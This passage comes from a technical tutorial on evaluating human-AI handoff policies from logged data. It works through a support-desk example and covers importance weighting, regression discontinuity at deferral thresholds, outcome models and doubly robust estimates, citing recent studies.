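Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had to rebuild their probabilities this way in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model in 23 sessions, totaling 350 turns, and rated 280 of its replies. At each turn the coach chose whether to use a tool, such as a web search, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. The system recorded these choices without their probabilities, so the evaluator faces the same problem as with handoffs to a human, even though the choices are not handoffs.

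Ozolcer and Bae trained one classifier to predict the tool choice and another to predict the style, using features of the conversation and the user. They multiplied the two predicted probabilities to estimate the probability of each pair of tool and style, which assumes the two choices are independent given those features. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools. They describe the tool gap as moderate and acknowledge that it can bias the results. They capped the ratio between the target policy's probability and the estimated one at 50 to limit the influence of any one turn.

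They also chose policies that the log could support. Their policy of always using a tool picks each kind of tool in the same proportions as the coach did in similar situations, so that its choices overlap with those in the log. It scored highest on their combined measure (0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524, against 0.044 for never using a tool). But for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, it did worse than never using tools on both satisfaction and an objective score. That finding is tentative because there were only seven users across four user types.

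Ozolcer and Bae present all of these estimates as values per turn, given the conversation so far, and do not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations. This limit is right for their data because their ratios correct for the choice at one turn, while a coach that always used tools would have produced different conversations from the start. To value whole conversations by this method, they would have had to multiply the ratios over about 15 turns per session. If each estimated probability were off by 10% in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of about four, and they had only 23 sessions to average over.

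### Support tables

Once every decision has a switch probability, the evaluator can tabulate how often each agent acted in each kind of state. For the support desk, the table is:

| State | Decisions | Human acted | Machine acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, routine | 6,000 | 600 | 5,400 |
| Step 1, difficult | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Step 2, on track, routine | 4,860 | 0 | 4,860 |
| Step 2, on track, difficult | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
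| Step 2, off track, routine | 540 | 270 | 270 |
| Step 2, off track, difficult | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The evaluator then compares each candidate policy with this table:

| Target policy | Least likely choice it needs | Tickets that follow it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Machine keeps an off-track ticket (50%) | 6,630 |
| Hand off off-track tickets only | Human takes an off-track ticket (50%) | 6,630 |
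| Human from the start | Human gets a routine ticket (10%) | 2,600 |
| Routine tickets to a human, off-track difficult ones at step 2 | Human gets a routine ticket (10%) | 2,100 |
| Machine starts, human finishes every ticket | Human takes an on-track ticket (0%) | 770, all off track |

The log doesn't contain enough information to estimate the last policy's success rate. The policy would send humans mostly on-track tickets, and the log has no record of how humans do on those. If humans failed on all of those tickets, the policy would succeed on 10.4% of tickets overall, and if they solved all of them, on 84.4%. Averaging the 770 matching tickets gives a misleading success rate of 40%, because they include no on-track tickets handled by humans. A larger log from the same desk would not narrow the range.

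The gap exists because the machine already solves 95% of on-track tickets, so the desk had no reason to hand them off. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between reward and coverage. A logging policy that concentrates on good actions gives less noisy estimates but may leave out actions that a target policy would take.

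Real histories have too many features to tabulate by hand. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) describes PoRT, an algorithm that uses regression trees to split the data into subgroups and flags those in which the probability of a choice is below a set bound. On a switching log, such a tree might show that staff almost never took over from the machine at night, even if nobody had thought to check for that. Gaps in very small subgroups may not matter much.

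An evaluator who finds an unsupported policy can drop it, flag it, or replace it with a similar policy that the log supports. Another common option is to leave out the tickets where support is missing. *DOLCE* (2025) warns that such trimming typically changes the population under study. If the support desk's evaluator left out all on-track tickets, the result would describe only off-track tickets, and the evaluator would have to report that.

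A positive probability also doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) documents failures in simulated logs where every probability was at least 2%. Li also found that effective sample size, a common warning sign that the next section explains, poorly predicted which of several policies a single log could evaluate well.

### Logs from a fixed threshold

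Many deferral systems compute a score and hand off every case above a fixed threshold. *TACIT-Switch*, for example, chooses its threshold on development data and keeps it fixed in deployment. Suppose the support desk gave every new ticket a risk score from 0 to 1 and handed off those that scored 0.7 or more. Every switch probability would be 0 or 1, and the log would contain no human outcomes below 0.7 and no machine outcomes at or above it.

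A *regression discontinuity* design uses the cases closest to the threshold. A ticket that scores 0.69 is much like one that scores 0.71, but the machine gets the first and a human the second. If the machine solves 55% of tickets just below the threshold and humans solve 65% of those just above, the effect of a handoff at the threshold is about 10 points. In symbols, with *K* for the score and *κ* for the threshold, the effect is

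E[*Y* | *K* just above *κ*] − E[*Y* | *K* just below *κ*]

where "just" means the limit as the score approaches *κ* from either side. In practice, the evaluator fits a curve to the outcomes on each side and measures the jump between them. The method assumes *continuity*: without the change of agent, the average outcome would not jump at the threshold, for either the human or the machine.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, apply this design to systems that defer single predictions to a human. They reject random deferral as impractical or unethical when human experts are involved, so they take the threshold as given. They consider two scenarios. In the first, the evaluator has the machine's prediction for every case, including the deferred ones. In the second, predictions for the deferred cases are missing, perhaps because running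 the model is expensive or its owner will not share them.

### When the machine's predictions are available

In the first scenario, the evaluator can check both predictions against the right answer for each deferred case, so there is no need to compare similar cases. The average difference is the effect of deferral on the deferred. Multiplying this by the share of cases deferred gives the system's gain in accuracy over the machine alone. The same calculation applies to the support desk, where the 3,370 handoffs raised success by 12.8 points on those tickets, or 4.3 points over all tickets.

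Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems. One defers whenever the model is unsure, and the other six also take account of how good the human is. For the most accurate system on each of five datasets, the main text gives these results (its appendix has slightly different figures for some of them):

| Dataset | Cases | Human's advantage on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 50,000 | 9.5 points if the system defers everything, 41.7 if it defers 10% |
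| Everyday images | 10,000 | 1.9 points, rising to 26.5 |
| Hate speech | 25,000 | 1.9 points, rising to 29.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 4,400 | Largest at 20.9 points, when the system defers 20% |
| Galaxy images | 10,000 | Negative if the system defers more than 30%, otherwise no significant gain |

The advantage usually grows as the system defers less, because it then defers only the cases where the human is most useful. The individual comparisons can also be broken down by group. On the X-rays, Palomba and colleagues found a significant benefit for male patients but not for female ones, and concluded that deferral helps only men. But the estimates for women were also positive, and at a deferral rate of 20% the test set has only about 180 deferred X-rays, which may be too few to detect a benefit.

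The first scenario works because a prediction can be marked right or wrong whether or not anyone acts on it. A support reply that the machine drafted but nobody sent has no outcome to evaluate. So for tasks with several steps, having the machine's output for handed-off cases is not enough to put the evaluator in the first scenario.

### What the threshold effect shows

Without the machine's predictions, Palomba and colleagues estimate the jump in accuracy from machine to human at the threshold. On the synthetic data, when the machine kept only 20% of cases, the human was 35.6 points less accurate than the machine at the threshold, but about 20 points more accurate over all deferred cases. Deferral helped on average, but the system deferred too much, and the machine should have handled the cases near the threshold. When the machine kept 60%, the human was 48.5 points more accurate at the threshold,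 so the system should have deferred more. The estimated jump was statistically close to zero when the machine kept 40% to 50%, where the system was also most accurate.

On the real datasets, most of the threshold effects were not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues suggest this was because the test sets were too small and because humans and machines were about equally good near the threshold. One exception was a hate-speech system where the human was 34.8 points better at the threshold when the machine kept 90% of cases.

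Continuity cannot be tested directly, but an evaluator can look for signs that it fails:

- Scores that bunch on one side of the threshold may mean that someone is manipulating them. Customers who learn that the word "refund" gets them a human could do this at a support desk.
- A jump at a made-up threshold, where the agent doesn't change, suggests that outcomes jump for other reasons.
- A jump in something that the handoff cannot affect, such as the customer's age, means that the cases on either side were different to begin with.

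The galaxy data failed the tests on bunching and made-up thresholds because most scores clustered around one value. The hate-speech data passed all the tests that Palomba and colleagues ran. Human behaviour can also break continuity, for example if experts try harder on cases they know the machine has deferred.

Even a sound estimate applies only at the threshold. The support desk could use it to decide whether to move from 0.70 to 0.72, but a move to 0.90 depends on how the machine would handle tickets that score between 0.70 and 0.90, and it has never finished one of those. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) notes that estimating effects away from existing thresholds takes additional restrictions. A past change of threshold can help. If the desk used 0.7 in spring and 0.8 in summer, tickets that scored in between went to humans in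 spring and to the machine in summer. Palomba and colleagues explain that an evaluator could then estimate the effect over that whole range, provided that, across the two seasons, the staff and the machine were comparable and the machine's success rate varied with the score in a similar way.

Long tasks add another difficulty because the desk may recompute the score after every message. A ticket that scores 0.69 stays with the machine now but may cross the threshold after the next reply. The jump therefore compares handing off now with possibly handing off later, which makes it a blip with the logging policy as its continuation. Moving the threshold also changes the decision rule at every step, which changes the mix of tickets that reach later steps.

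### Logs that are partly random

Some organisations randomise a small share of cases and apply a fixed rule to the rest. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses both parts of such a log. It computes an *approximate propensity score* for each case, which is the average probability that the logging policy would choose a given action for cases with almost the same features. The score equals the true switch probability in the randomised part, is 0 or 1 well inside the deterministic part, and falls in between near a threshold. If the rule is complicated, the evaluator can run it on many slightly altered copies of a case and average its choices, which requires a working copy of the rule.

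Narita and colleagues then compare outcomes under different actions among cases whose score is strictly between 0 and 1, adjusting for the score. To estimate the value of any target policy from this comparison, they assume that the difference in outcome between two actions is the same for every case. With two agents, the target policy's value is then the logging policy's value plus this difference times the change in the share of cases handed off.

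The assumption of a constant difference is very strong, and data from a log can sometimes disprove it. At the support desk, handing an off-track ticket to a human raises the solve rate by 30 percentage points. The machine already solves 95% of on-track tickets, so the same gain there would require humans to solve 125% of them. Narita and colleagues suggest assuming a constant difference only within groups of similar cases. But each group then needs cases that could have gone to either the machine or a human, and the on-track tickets include none.

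In a simulation where 1% of cases were random, the method was slightly more accurate than using the random cases alone (a typical error of about 0.113 against 0.118). In another with a fully deterministic log, its error was about 0.055, against 0.342 for a regression model with the wrong functional form. The difference between actions was constant in both simulations, so they don't test the method when it varies.

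Narita and colleagues also analysed a coupon campaign at Mercari, an online marketplace, which offered coupons to the 80% of customers with the highest predicted benefit. A simple comparison suggested that the coupon recommendation lowered spending by 17% of the average, while their method estimated that it raised spending by 35% to 92%, depending on how wide a band around the threshold they used. Those estimates use only 3% to 11% of the 89,486 customers, and the one from the narrowest band is too noisy to rule out no effect. Without the constant-difference assumption, the estimates apply only to customers at the threshold. Narita and colleagues conclude that a slightly lower threshold would still be profitable, but the data provide no evidence for offering the coupon to everyone.

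## Reweighting logged trajectories

Of the support desk's 10,000 tickets, 6,630 went exactly as they would have under the policy of handing off only off-track tickets. These matching tickets succeeded 88.6% of the time, but the policy's true success rate is 80.7%. The matching tickets include too few difficult and off-track tickets, which succeed less often than the rest, because the desk sent half of the difficult tickets to a human at step 1 and left half of the off-track ones with the machine. *Importance weighting* corrects this by giving more weight to matching tickets that were less likely to match.

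### Which probabilities the evaluator needs

The probability of a logged trajectory is a product over its steps. At each step the system reaches a state, the switching policy picks an agent, and the agent picks an action. A new switching policy changes only the probability of picking each agent. If we divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy, everything else cancels and leaves the *importance weight*:

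*w* = ∏ₜ *π*(*d*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *μ*(*d*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

The value of the target policy is the average, over logged tasks, of the weight times the outcome:

*V*(*π*) = E[*w* · *Y*]

A trajectory twice as likely under the target policy as in the log gets a weight of 2, and a trajectory the target policy would never produce gets 0. The formula is exact if the log has overlap. The probability that a task stops after a given step also cancels, as *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes, so tasks of different lengths can go into the same average.

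The cancellation matters most for the human, since nobody can write down the probability that a member of staff would type a particular reply. It holds only if both agents respond to a given history in the same way under either policy. If the desk has updated the machine since the log, each machine step multiplies the weight by the new machine's probability of the recorded reply divided by the old machine's.

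Those factors are very hard to use when the replies are free text. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used logs from one language model to evaluate another on four kinds of simulated task, with no human involved. The trajectory ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain weighting ranked the candidate models badly, even though it used the logged model's own probabilities. The rank correlation with true performance averaged −0.61. Most of the rankings covered only five policies, so the individual correlations are unreliable, but the ratios vary too much to give a usable average in any case. Weighting is therefore unlikely to work for evaluating a change to both the switching rule and the machine.

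A log that records actions but not who took them also brings the agents' probabilities back. Write *p*₁(*a* | *h*) for the human's probability of taking action *a* and *p*₀(*a* | *h*) for the machine's. Each factor in the weight becomes

[*π*(1 | *h*) *p*₁(*a* | *h*) + *π*(0 | *h*) *p*₀(*a* | *h*)] / [*μ*(1 | *h*) *p*₁(*a* | *h*) + *μ*(0 | *h*) *p*₀(*a* | *h*)]

In a human-only log, *μ*(1 | *h*) is 1, so the denominator is the human's probability of taking the recorded action. If the log records which agent acted, the evaluator does not have to estimate these probabilities.

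### The support desk, reweighted

For the policy that hands off only off-track tickets, the calculation is:

| Tickets that match the policy | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, on track, machine finishes | 4,860 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 5,400 | 5,130 |
| Difficult, on track, machine finishes | 1,000 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Routine, off track, human finishes | 270 | 1/(0.9 × 0.5) = 2.22 | 600 | 240 |
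| Difficult, off track, human finishes | 500 | 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 | 2,000 | 800 |
| All | 6,630 | | 10,000 | 8,070 |

The result is 80.7%, the true value. To estimate the success rate of the machine alone, the evaluator replaces the 770 off-track tickets that the machine handed off with the 770 that it kept, using the same weights. The total is then 7,290 successes, or 72.9%. The evaluator can therefore recover the desk's gain of 4.3 points from the log without knowing how good either agent is.

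As a check, the weights should add up to roughly the actual number of tickets. For the policy where the machine starts every ticket and a human finishes it, they add up to only 2,600, because the log has no on-track handoffs. The weighted successes total 1,040, so the formula returns 10.4%, the same figure it would give if humans had failed on every on-track ticket.

Even where overlap holds, weighting costs precision. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give about the same precision:

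*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / 19,333, or about 5,170. It depends only on the weights, so it can overstate the precision. In this log the tickets with the largest weight, 4, also fail most often, and the real precision is closer to that of 3,490 new tickets.

### Plain, normalised and clipped weights

The estimate described so far, called the *plain* estimate, is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many logs, but it depends on how many tickets happened to match the policy. Suppose that 630 routine tickets went to a human at step 1 instead of the expected 600, and that their success rate stayed the same. Each has a weight of 10 under the policy of using a human from the start, so the plain estimate of that policy's value rises from 81.0% to 83.9%.

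*Normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets, which brings the estimate back to 81.4%. The estimate has a small bias that disappears as the log grows. In a log with gaps, however, normalising removes the warning. For the policy with the missing on-track handoffs, it returns 40%, which looks like an ordinary result.

*Clipping* limits the damage that a few large weights can do. Agarwal and Kakade describe two versions, one that replaces any weight above a threshold with the threshold itself and one that sets it to zero. Either version reduces the noise and adds bias wherever a weight exceeds the threshold. For the policy that hands off only off-track tickets, the methods compare as follows, where the *standard error* is the typical size of the random error:

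| Method | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 80.7% | 0.82 points |
| Normalised weights | 80.7% | 0.67 points |
| Weights capped at 2 | 76.5% | 0.70 points |
| Weights capped at 2, then normalised | 85.5% | 0.49 points |
| Running the policy on 10,000 new tickets | 80.7% | 0.39 points |

The capped estimate of 76.5% makes the policy look worse than the desk's current one (77.2%), though it is 3.5 points better. Normalising after the cap makes the gain look more than twice its true size, because the cap reduces the influence of the off-track tickets, which succeed least often. With about 100 tickets, the noise would be ten times as large, and plain and capped weights would have about the same total error. An evaluator who clips should report the estimate at several caps, since an estimate that changes a lot with the cap depends heavily on a few tickets.

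The largest weight also limits what an evaluator can guarantee. One of Agarwal and Kakade's bounds uses only the largest weight and the number of cases. With a largest weight of 4 and 10,000 tickets, it puts the plain estimate within 5.4 points of the truth with 95% probability. Their sharper bound also uses the variance and narrows the margin to 2.3 points.

### The cost of length

Each switching decision multiplies the weight by another factor, so the loss of precision compounds. In the ten-step coin-toss log from the previous section, the roughly 10 trajectories that match a fixed policy each have a weight of 1,024. If the policy succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is about 29 points with plain weights and 13 with normalised ones. Reducing the normalised error to one point would take about 1.6 million tasks. With 20 steps, a log of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of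 containing a match, so the plain estimate would almost always be zero.

Logs that mostly agree with the target policy give a larger effective sample size, but it still shrinks as tasks get longer. If the logging policy makes the target policy's choice 90% of the time at each step, 10,000 tasks have an effective sample size of about 3,490 after ten steps and about 50 after fifty.

This problem may not show up in a log. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weight is 2.8 for tasks of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. When estimated from 100,000 simulated tasks, the variance came out lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is higher, because trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear. The effective sample size is then misleading too, because it is calculated only from the weights in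 the log. The sum of the weights is a better warning, since it will usually be far below the number of tasks.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), values grew too large for the computer to store and became infinite. Replacing them with substitute values gave misleading results, and the paper concludes that by the time this happens, any finding deserves great scepticism. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying ratios prevents the overflow but does not reduce the variance.

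*Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) applies weights to both arms of a randomised live trial to estimate the difference between two policies with less noise. When outcomes arrive after many steps, the weights shrink to zero and the method gives the ordinary difference between the two arms' averages, so weighting stops helping here too.

### Keeping the product short

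If handoffs are permanent, every factor after the handoff is 1, because both policies leave the ticket with the human with probability 1. In the ten-step log, the policy of using a human from the start would then match about 5,000 tickets with a weight of 2. The machine-alone policy would still match only about 10, because the coin must pick the machine at all ten steps, so the baseline an organisation needs to judge whether deferral helps is the hardest to estimate from such a log. If the desk instead had only a 5% chance of handing off at each step, about 6,000 tickets would match the machine-alone policy, while a policy that hands off at step 5 would have weights of about 25.

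*Per-decision* weights make estimates somewhat more precise by applying only the factors for decisions made before a quantity is determined. Suppose the evaluator wants to know what share of tickets would reach step 2 off track if the machine always started. The choice at step 2 cannot affect this, so all 1,540 off-track tickets count, with weights of 1.11 or 2, and the estimate is 26% with a standard error of 0.63 points. The full weights for the policy that hands off these tickets would discard half of them and raise the standard error to 0.93 points. Per-decision weights also work for costs that build up during a task, such as a charge for each step of human work. They don't help with a success that is recorded only at the end, because every decision comes before it.

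Evaluators can also estimate a quantity that needs fewer factors. The blip with the logging policy as its continuation changes only one decision, so only one factor differs from 1. Sawarni and colleagues randomised each review with probability one half in their experiments, so that factor is 2 however long the task is. Too few trajectories would match a whole policy, so they estimated its gain with a fitted model of the effects, which the next section covers.

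Another option is to evaluate only small changes to the current policy. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) is part of recent work on such "adjacent" policies. In the ten-step log, a policy that hands control to the human 60% of the time at every step, instead of 50%, would have an effective sample size of about 6,760. The desk could learn from this whether to move in that direction, but not how far.

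A more ambitious repair is to weight the states a task reaches instead of its whole trajectory. Trajectory weighting discards a task the first time the logged choice differs from the target policy's, even if the task later returns to a situation that the target policy would also have reached. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that a moderately large log from a fully random policy should contain enough information to evaluate any policy, yet trajectory weighting still needs exponentially more data as tasks get longer. *State-visit* weights (called marginal weights in the literature) divide the probability that the target policy reaches a state by the probability that the logging policy does. If a ticket's future depended only on its difficulty and whether it is on track, about half of the tickets in the ten-step log would count toward the final outcome,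 instead of only 10 tickets.

State-visit weights require the recorded state to contain everything in the past that affects the future, which is a demanding condition. For example, a customer who has been passed back and forth three times is probably less patient than the state "on track" suggests. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* notes that without a state this complete, the variance of general-purpose methods grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when they add an outcome model. The evaluator also has to estimate the probability of each state under a policy that nobody has run. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that state-visit weights do not make up for a lack of overlap.

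### Records of humans working alone

Many organisations considering a machine have only records of what their staff did. At the support desk, where replies are free text, such a log could show only how well humans do alone. A log can show more if both agents choose from a short list of actions, because the humans will sometimes have done what the machine would do.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, study this case for single decisions. Each record holds the features *x* of a case, the action *a* that a human chose, and the outcome of that action only. They want to train a machine and a *router*, which is a switching policy for one decision. In the notation used here, they choose both to maximise the average over records of

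*π*(1 | *x*) · (*Y* − *c*) + *π*(0 | *x*) · [*p*₀(*a* | *x*) / *p*₁(*a* | *x*)] · *Y*

The human's part needs no weight because a human made every decision in the log. In the machine's part, each outcome's weight is the probability that the machine would choose the logged action divided by the probability that the human would. If staff offer a refund to 80% of similar customers and a voucher to 20%, and the machine would always offer a voucher, the refund records get a weight of 0 and the voucher records a weight of 5. Gao and colleagues estimated the human probabilities with a random forest, a standard prediction method, and capped the weights at 10.

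One of their datasets contains sentences from biomedical papers that five crowd workers had labelled. The scores below are correct decisions on 300 test sentences, less the cost of the human decisions:

| Cost of a human decision | Human alone | Machine alone | Router and machine | Router that also picks the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
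| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |

The router that could not choose the worker clearly beat both the human and the machine only at a cost of 0.1. At 0.05, its lead over the human was within the margins of error. Choosing the worker helped more, because one of the five workers was right only 64% of the time and the router that could choose never used that worker. Estimating the value of a policy that chooses the worker requires another weight, one divided by the probability that the worker who handled the case was assigned to it. On a set of images with a human cost of 0.3, the router and machine together scored 79.2, compared with 66.5 for the machine alone and 53.8 for humans alone. With a larger neural network, the gain over the machine alone fell from 12.7 to 8.7.

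These scores measure the quality of systems trained with the weighted formula, not how accurately the formula estimates a policy's value. The datasets were labelling tasks with known answers, which the researchers hid during training and used for scoring. An organisation with a real log would not have those answers, so it would have to evaluate policies with the formula alone.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, extend the method to actions that humans never take in some kinds of cases. The formula counts the outcomes of those actions as zero. Where domain knowledge supports it, they propose assuming that experts who always make the same choice are right and that the alternative would do worse. They show that the resulting bias is no larger than the loss from the experts' own mistakes. The assumption makes sense for a moderator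 who always removes a certain kind of post, but it would be a poor one for the support desk's on-track tickets, which never go to a human although a human would probably solve most of them.

In longer tasks, the steps that a human would keep still need no weight, and the steps that the machine would take each need a ratio of action probabilities. Matching records would again become rare as tasks got longer, and errors in the estimated human probabilities would multiply, as in the health-coach example. The studies also assume that rewards arrive immediately, that staff behave the same once the machine is in use, and that the records contain every reason the staff had for their choices.

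## Modelling the outcomes that were not observed

Weighting estimates a policy's value from the tickets that followed it. For the policy of handing off only off-track tickets, it gives a weight of zero to 3,370 of the support desk's 10,000 tickets. An evaluator can still use those tickets by taking similar tickets that did follow the policy and predicting from them how each would have gone. These methods fit an *outcome model*, which predicts the result of a choice from the recorded history. They are usually less noisy than weighting, but if the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and the log may not show the error.

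### Working backward from the last step

Let *Q*ₜ(*h*, *d*) be the expected outcome if agent *d* acts at step *t* after history *h* and the target policy makes every later switching decision. Let *V*ₜ(*h*) be the expected outcome if the target policy makes the decision at step *t* as well. Backward estimation starts at the last step, where the log shows outcomes directly. For the policy that hands off only off-track tickets:

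1. Find the success rate at step 2 for each state and agent. The machine succeeds on 95% of on-track tickets, and humans on 40% of the off-track ones they take over.
2. Give every ticket that reached step 2 the value it would have under the target policy, whoever actually finished it: 95% if it was on track and 40% if it was off track.
3. Average these values over the tickets the machine started, separately for each difficulty class. This gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% for routine tickets and 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5% for difficult ones.
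4. Average over all new tickets: 0.6 × 89.5% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 80.7%.

When histories have too many features for a table, a regression at each step replaces the averages, a method called *fitted Q evaluation*. The alternative is a *dynamics model*, which estimates how often each state follows another and then simulates tickets under the target policy. On the support desk, both methods give the same answer because they use the same averages.

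*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) explains that estimates from a fitted model have low variance and negligible bias if the log contains enough examples of each choice in each state. In most real problems it doesn't, so the model has to generalise from similar cases. If the model cannot represent the true values, the estimate is biased, and the size of the bias is hard to work out from the data.

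Errors also grow with the length of a task. In fitted evaluation, the predictions for one step are the training targets for the step before, so an error at the last step carries back to the first. In a dynamics model, errors compound over successive steps. If a ticket stays on track with probability 0.95 at each step and the model estimates 0.97, then after ten steps 60% of tickets are still on track, but the model predicts 74%.

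### One human success rate for two jobs

An outcome model can match the log well on average and still be badly wrong about a particular policy. Suppose the evaluator's model has the right success rates for the machine but uses a single rate for humans, the 61.7% they achieved on all the tickets they received. The model predicts the correct total number of successes for the tickets that humans handled.

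That rate mixes the tickets that humans started with the off-track ones they took over, where they succeeded only 40% of the time. The target policy only ever asks humans to take over, and it hands off 26% of tickets, so the model's estimate is

0.74 × 95% + 0.26 × 61.7% = 86.3%

The estimated gain over the machine alone is 13.4 points, but the true gain is 7.8. More tickets would not help, since the model would converge to the same wrong rate, only with less uncertainty. The error would disappear if the model let the human success rate depend on when the human took over and on whether the ticket was off track. On a real log, however, an evaluator has to guess which of many such distinctions matter.

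### Correcting the model with observed outcomes

The 770 tickets that humans took over show that the model is wrong, because it predicts 475 successes and the log contains 308. A *doubly robust* estimate uses such gaps to correct the model. For a single decision, it gives each ticket the value

*V̂*(*h*) + *ρ* · (*Y* − *Q̂*(*h*, *d*)), where *ρ* = *π*(*d* | *h*) / *μ*(*d* | *h*)

The hats mark the model's predictions, and *ρ* is the importance weight for one decision. The average of *ρ* · *Q̂*(*h*, *d*) over the logging policy's choices equals *V̂*(*h*), so the predictions cancel on average, whatever they are, and leave the weighted outcome, which is unbiased.

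Jiang and Li extend this to several steps by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome is the corrected value of the next step. With two steps and an outcome at the end:

*D*₂ = *V̂*₂(*h*₂) + *ρ*₂ · (*Y* − *Q̂*₂(*h*₂, *d*₂))

*D*₁ = *V̂*₁(*h*₁) + *ρ*₁ · (*D*₂ − *Q̂*₁(*h*₁, *d*₁))

The estimate is the average of *D*₁ over all tickets. A ticket that went to a human at step 1 has *ρ*₁ = 0 under the off-track policy, so it contributes only the model's prediction. A ticket that followed the policy throughout also contributes the gap between its actual outcome and the prediction, multiplied by its full weight.

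For the pooled model, the only gaps that don't average out to zero are those on the off-track tickets that humans took over:

| Tickets | Number | Successes predicted | Successes in the log | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, off track, human finishes | 270 | 166.5 | 108 | 2.22 | −130 |
| Difficult, off track, human finishes | 500 | 308.3 | 200 | 4 | −433 |
| All | 770 | 474.8 | 308 | | −563 |

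Over 10,000 tickets, 563 successes are 5.6 points, and 86.3% − 5.6 = 80.7%, the true value.

The estimate is also right if the outcome model is correct and the switch probabilities are wrong. Suppose the evaluator ignores difficulty and assumes that every ticket had a 26% chance of a handoff at step 1. Plain weighting would then return 83.6%. With a correct outcome model, the doubly robust estimate is still 80.7%, because there are no systematic gaps between predicted and observed outcomes for the wrong weights to multiply. If both are wrong in the ways described, the estimate is 81.8%, so the method needs at least one of them to be right.

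If a randomised rule made the switching decisions, the evaluator knows their probabilities, and a poor outcome model only reduces precision. On the support desk the loss is small, since the standard error of the doubly robust estimate is 0.60 points with the correct model and 0.62 with the pooled one. The standard error is 0.82 with plain weights and 0.67 with normalised ones.

This guarantee requires the evaluator to fit the outcome model on different tickets from the ones whose predictions it corrects. Otherwise the model will have partly memorised the outcomes, and the gaps will look too small. Jiang and Li suggest splitting the log in two. Sawarni and colleagues divide their tasks into five groups and predict each group with a model fitted on the other four, keeping all decisions from one task in the same group because they share an outcome. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without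 Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) proposes avoiding this split for single decisions by adjusting a model's predictions on its own training data. Its adjusted direct estimate targets the value of the fitted model, while its doubly robust estimate targets the true value of the policy.

A doubly robust estimate still needs overlap. For the policy where the machine starts every ticket and a human finishes it, the pooled model predicts 61.7%, and correcting its predictions for off-track tickets lowers this to 56.0%. The log has no data to correct its predictions for on-track tickets, so the 56.0% still depends on uncorrected predictions for three-quarters of all tickets.

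The method also leaves much of the noise in long tasks. Jiang and Li show that a good model removes the variance from the logging policy's random choices, but the weights still multiply the randomness in the outcomes and in how a task unfolds. If chance at the last step decided whether a task succeeds in the ten-step coin-toss log, even a perfect outcome model would leave a standard error of about 13 points, down from 29 with plain weights.

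### Modelling the effect of a handoff

An outcome model has to predict how every ticket will end, so it must include all the features that make some tickets harder than others under any agent. A *structural nested mean model* describes only how much a handoff changes the outcome, so it can leave the baseline difficulty of the tickets unspecified. It models the blip *b*(*h*; *π*) from the section on choosing a comparison, usually as a weighted sum of a few features of the history.

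The estimation again runs backward, and the important step is to remove the effects of later handoffs before comparing the agents at an earlier one. On the support desk:

1. At step 2, humans succeed on 40% of off-track tickets and the machine on 10%, so the blip is 0.30.
2. Of the 2,000 difficult tickets that the machine started, 1,200 succeeded (60%). The desk handed off 500 of them, a quarter, at step 2.
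3. Without those later handoffs, the success rate would have been lower by 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5 points, or 52.5%.
4. Humans who received difficult tickets at step 1 succeeded on 60%, so the effect of the step-1 handoff is 60 − 52.5 = +7.5 points, if no later handoff would follow.

This matches the effect calculated earlier from the true probabilities, whereas a direct comparison of the two groups, at 60% each, would give zero.

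The same calculation works for other continuation policies. The corrected outcome for a ticket at step *t* is

*Y* − Σ (*d*ⱼ − *π*(*h*ⱼ)) · *b*(*h*ⱼ; *π*), summed over the later decisions *j* > *t*

If the continuation policy hands off every off-track ticket, the correction adds 0.30 for each of the 500 difficult off-track tickets that the machine kept. The machine's rate then rises to 67.5%, and the effect of the step-1 handoff becomes −7.5 points. Once the evaluator has the blips for a target policy, they can compute the policy's value with the sum given earlier.

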